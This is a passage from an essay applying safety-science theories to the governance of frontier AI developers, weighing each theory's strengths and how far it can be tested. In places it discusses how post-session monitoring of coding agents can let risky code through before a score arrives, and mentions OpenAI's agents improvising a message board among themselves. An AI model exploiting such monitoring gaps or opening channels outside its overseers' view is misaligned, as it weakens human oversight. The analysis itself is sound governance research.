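The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a different reason to distrust organisation charts. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that many formal structures reflect society's ideas of how a proper organisation should look. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, resources and better chances of survival, whether or not they help with the work. To maintain the appearance of conformity, organisations let their formal structures become detached from one another and from daily activity. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) added that organisations in the same field often become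 more alike as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the same basic design. This may be because a good idea spread, because each company needed something that investors, governments and recruits would recognise as a safety policy, or both. The documents alone are not enough to tell how far the policies guide decisions.

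Leveson's group does distinguish the official structure from the real one. Dulac and colleagues drew the control structure of Walkerton's water system twice, as its designers intended it and as it stood at the time of the accident. Between those two points, Ontario had closed a government laboratory that tested water, and nobody required the private laboratories that replaced it to report contamination to the ministries concerned. The second diagram is more informative, but the group drew it after some 2,400 people had fallen ill and seven had died, when a good deal of evidence was available. Outsiders studying an AI company before a disaster can usually draw only the intended structure.

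Meyer and Rowan's argument is strongest against checklists that rely on public documents. Such a checklist can show that a published description is incomplete, but an organization that passes may still have poor practices. Law can narrow the gap between published policy and practice over time. The penalties in California's SB 53, for example, can make even a policy written for show binding on the company.

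### Decay with nothing broken

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Carlucci and colleagues used to study policy drift. FRAM describes work as a set of activities, each with six features: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be in place, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. Activities connect when the product of one becomes a feature of another. The analyst then considers what happens if several activities are done loosely at the same time, with each still within its normal range.

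Suppose three independent checks each miss one in ten harmful code changes, so that one in a thousand gets past all three. If a growing workload raises each miss rate to two in ten, eight in a thousand get through. The team running each check sees a modest decline in its own catch rate, while the risk to the company rises eightfold.

Carlucci and colleagues' model of a coding agent has six such activities. One is the decision to accept new code, which depends on the developer, the agent, the company's review rules and a risk score from the monitoring system. But Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring that reviewed agents' sessions after they ended, so the score could arrive when the code was already in use. The reviewer would then decide without the score, even though the monitor works and the reviewer follows the rules.

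STAMP can describe much the same problem. Dulac and colleagues use the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without matching changes elsewhere, and they list it among the causes of accidents. A FRAM analyst would say that nothing failed, while a STAMP analyst would say that control had become inadequate. The disagreement is partly about words, but in practice STPA examines control actions one at a time, so an analyst can easily overlook several small weaknesses that are harmless separately.

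FRAM has its own limits. It depends on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents to work from. It also assumes that machines vary little, which is untrue of AI agents, so the researchers had to drop that assumption. They discarded two of their draft patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management.

*Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) describes Hollnagel's wider approach, resilience engineering, as one of the newest schools in the field. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises the school under several of its names, including Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, puts the word "model" in quotation marks when she presents FRAM, which suggests that she doubts it is one. Still, FRAM's supporters are right that a control structure drawn once will not reveal slow decay. The repeated measurements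 that Carlucci and colleagues propose would help with either method.

### Two older theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways (interactive complexity) and affect one another quickly (tight coupling). Extra safety devices add complexity and can make things worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

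Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied with studies of high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this record to technical expertise, backup for people and equipment, constant learning and trust in front-line staff. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

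Leveson and colleagues reject much of both theories. Perrow's chart put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, but airliners rarely crash, and oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. He classified whole industries, although engineers can design simple or complex systems within the same industry. He also treated redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, ignoring methods such as removing the hazard or separating the parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart.

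Leveson and colleagues criticise La Porte and Roberts for studying only organisations with good safety records, because this cannot show which habits made those organisations safe. The aircraft carriers that La Porte and Roberts studied also had advantages that a company competing on innovation lacks: stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge and, in peacetime, freedom to cancel flights.

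Both older schools can partly answer their critics. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex an industry was from how often it had accidents, and he asked for tests on systems he had not studied. Where disasters are rare, a short list of accidents is also weak evidence against him. Scott Sagan collected many near misses with nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues accept that these could show either sound safeguards or good luck. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini stated that the organisations they studied knew almost everything technical about their work, so they can say they were describing unusual organisations rather than recommending a method for others. The complaint that they studied only successes is harder to answer, because that would take a comparison with similar organisations that had accidents.

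Frontier AI weakens one of Leveson's replies to Perrow. She and her colleagues write that engineers start with a blank slate and usually control how complex their designs are. Developers don't design the inside of a trained model this way, though they can still simplify its surroundings, for example by cutting its network access or keeping agents from contacting one another. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised was an interaction of the kind Perrow warned about.

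In the carrier studies, junior sailors can abort landings, and Leveson and colleagues accept that this is safe because aborting almost always leads to a safer state. Stopping a test of an AI model is usually similar, so a developer could let any member of staff do it. Restarting the test is riskier and should be decided by someone who understands the whole situation.

### Whether anyone can test these models

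Leveson and colleagues write that their method has proved practical on real systems, including American missile defence and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. That shows that people can use the method, but not that its results are correct. They also report that NASA's managers found the simulated effects of schedule pressure "very compelling", but the managers could have found them compelling even if they were inaccurate.

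A model of an institution is hard to test because major accidents are rare and the institution changes while analysts study it, as NASA did. Managers who heed a good warning may also prevent the accident that would have confirmed it.

Checking a list of gaps for matches after an accident is too easy a test of the analysis that produced it. Carlucci and colleagues had listed the lack of a rule on who may pause an activity, and OpenAI promised to specify this after the Hugging Face attack. But their list had about 50 gaps, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching some feature of an accident by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 92 per cent.

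A fairer test would have one team analyse several companies with STPA and an equally experienced team analyse the same companies without it. Both would deposit their lists of predicted problems with a third party. After two or three years, judges who did not know which team wrote which list would compare the lists with the incidents that had occurred, counting false alarms as well as hits. Nobody has published such a test for AI companies.

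Without one, it is still reasonable to use checklists, since a missing owner or feedback channel is worth fixing even if it never causes an accident. Explanations should carry less weight unless they account for facts that a rival explanation does not. Simulations of institutions are best used to compare assumptions, and a regulator should not use them to set a budget or a deadline. The Vioxx team could use parts of its models only qualitatively because it lacked data, and frontier developers publish even less of the data a simulation would need.

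### Citizens as a source of feedback

Control diagrams of a society usually put government near the top and the public near the bottom, where it supplies complaints, votes and reports of harm. The AI Safety Camp model reduces public opinion to a level of "grievance". This makes sense from the regulator's position, but in a democracy citizens also give the regulator its authority. A protest against a data centre may contain information about noise or water use, but it may also be a claim that residents, not the agency, should decide.

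Control models may also favour central power. When two controllers conflict, the obvious fix is to add a higher one to settle it, and Spencer's recommendation of a single body to oversee financial regulation follows this pattern. Colorado's first AI law would look like a coordination problem on a control diagram, although the legislators who passed it saw it as a decision their state had the right to make.

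STAMP does not require any of this. Leveson would leave most safety duties with companies, and an analyst can draw voters and courts as controllers of the government. The participants in the Dutch welfare study added complaint routes and elected bodies to their map. Analysts can also include civil liberties among the things to protect, so that reading every AI researcher's private messages would violate a constraint.

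These additions help with outcomes but not with legitimacy. If two control structures prevented the same accidents, but voters had chosen one and a company or a ministry had imposed the other, the method would give no reason to prefer the one voters chose. Basir's framework includes a council of affected people, which contributes value judgements and reports of harm, and an officer who handles appeals. But the governance board approves the limits and decides how much risk is acceptable, and Basir does not say who appoints the board.

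An analyst can at least record who can remove each controller and who can overturn its decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's directors owed their first duty to humanity, but the public had no vote on who the directors were or what they decided.
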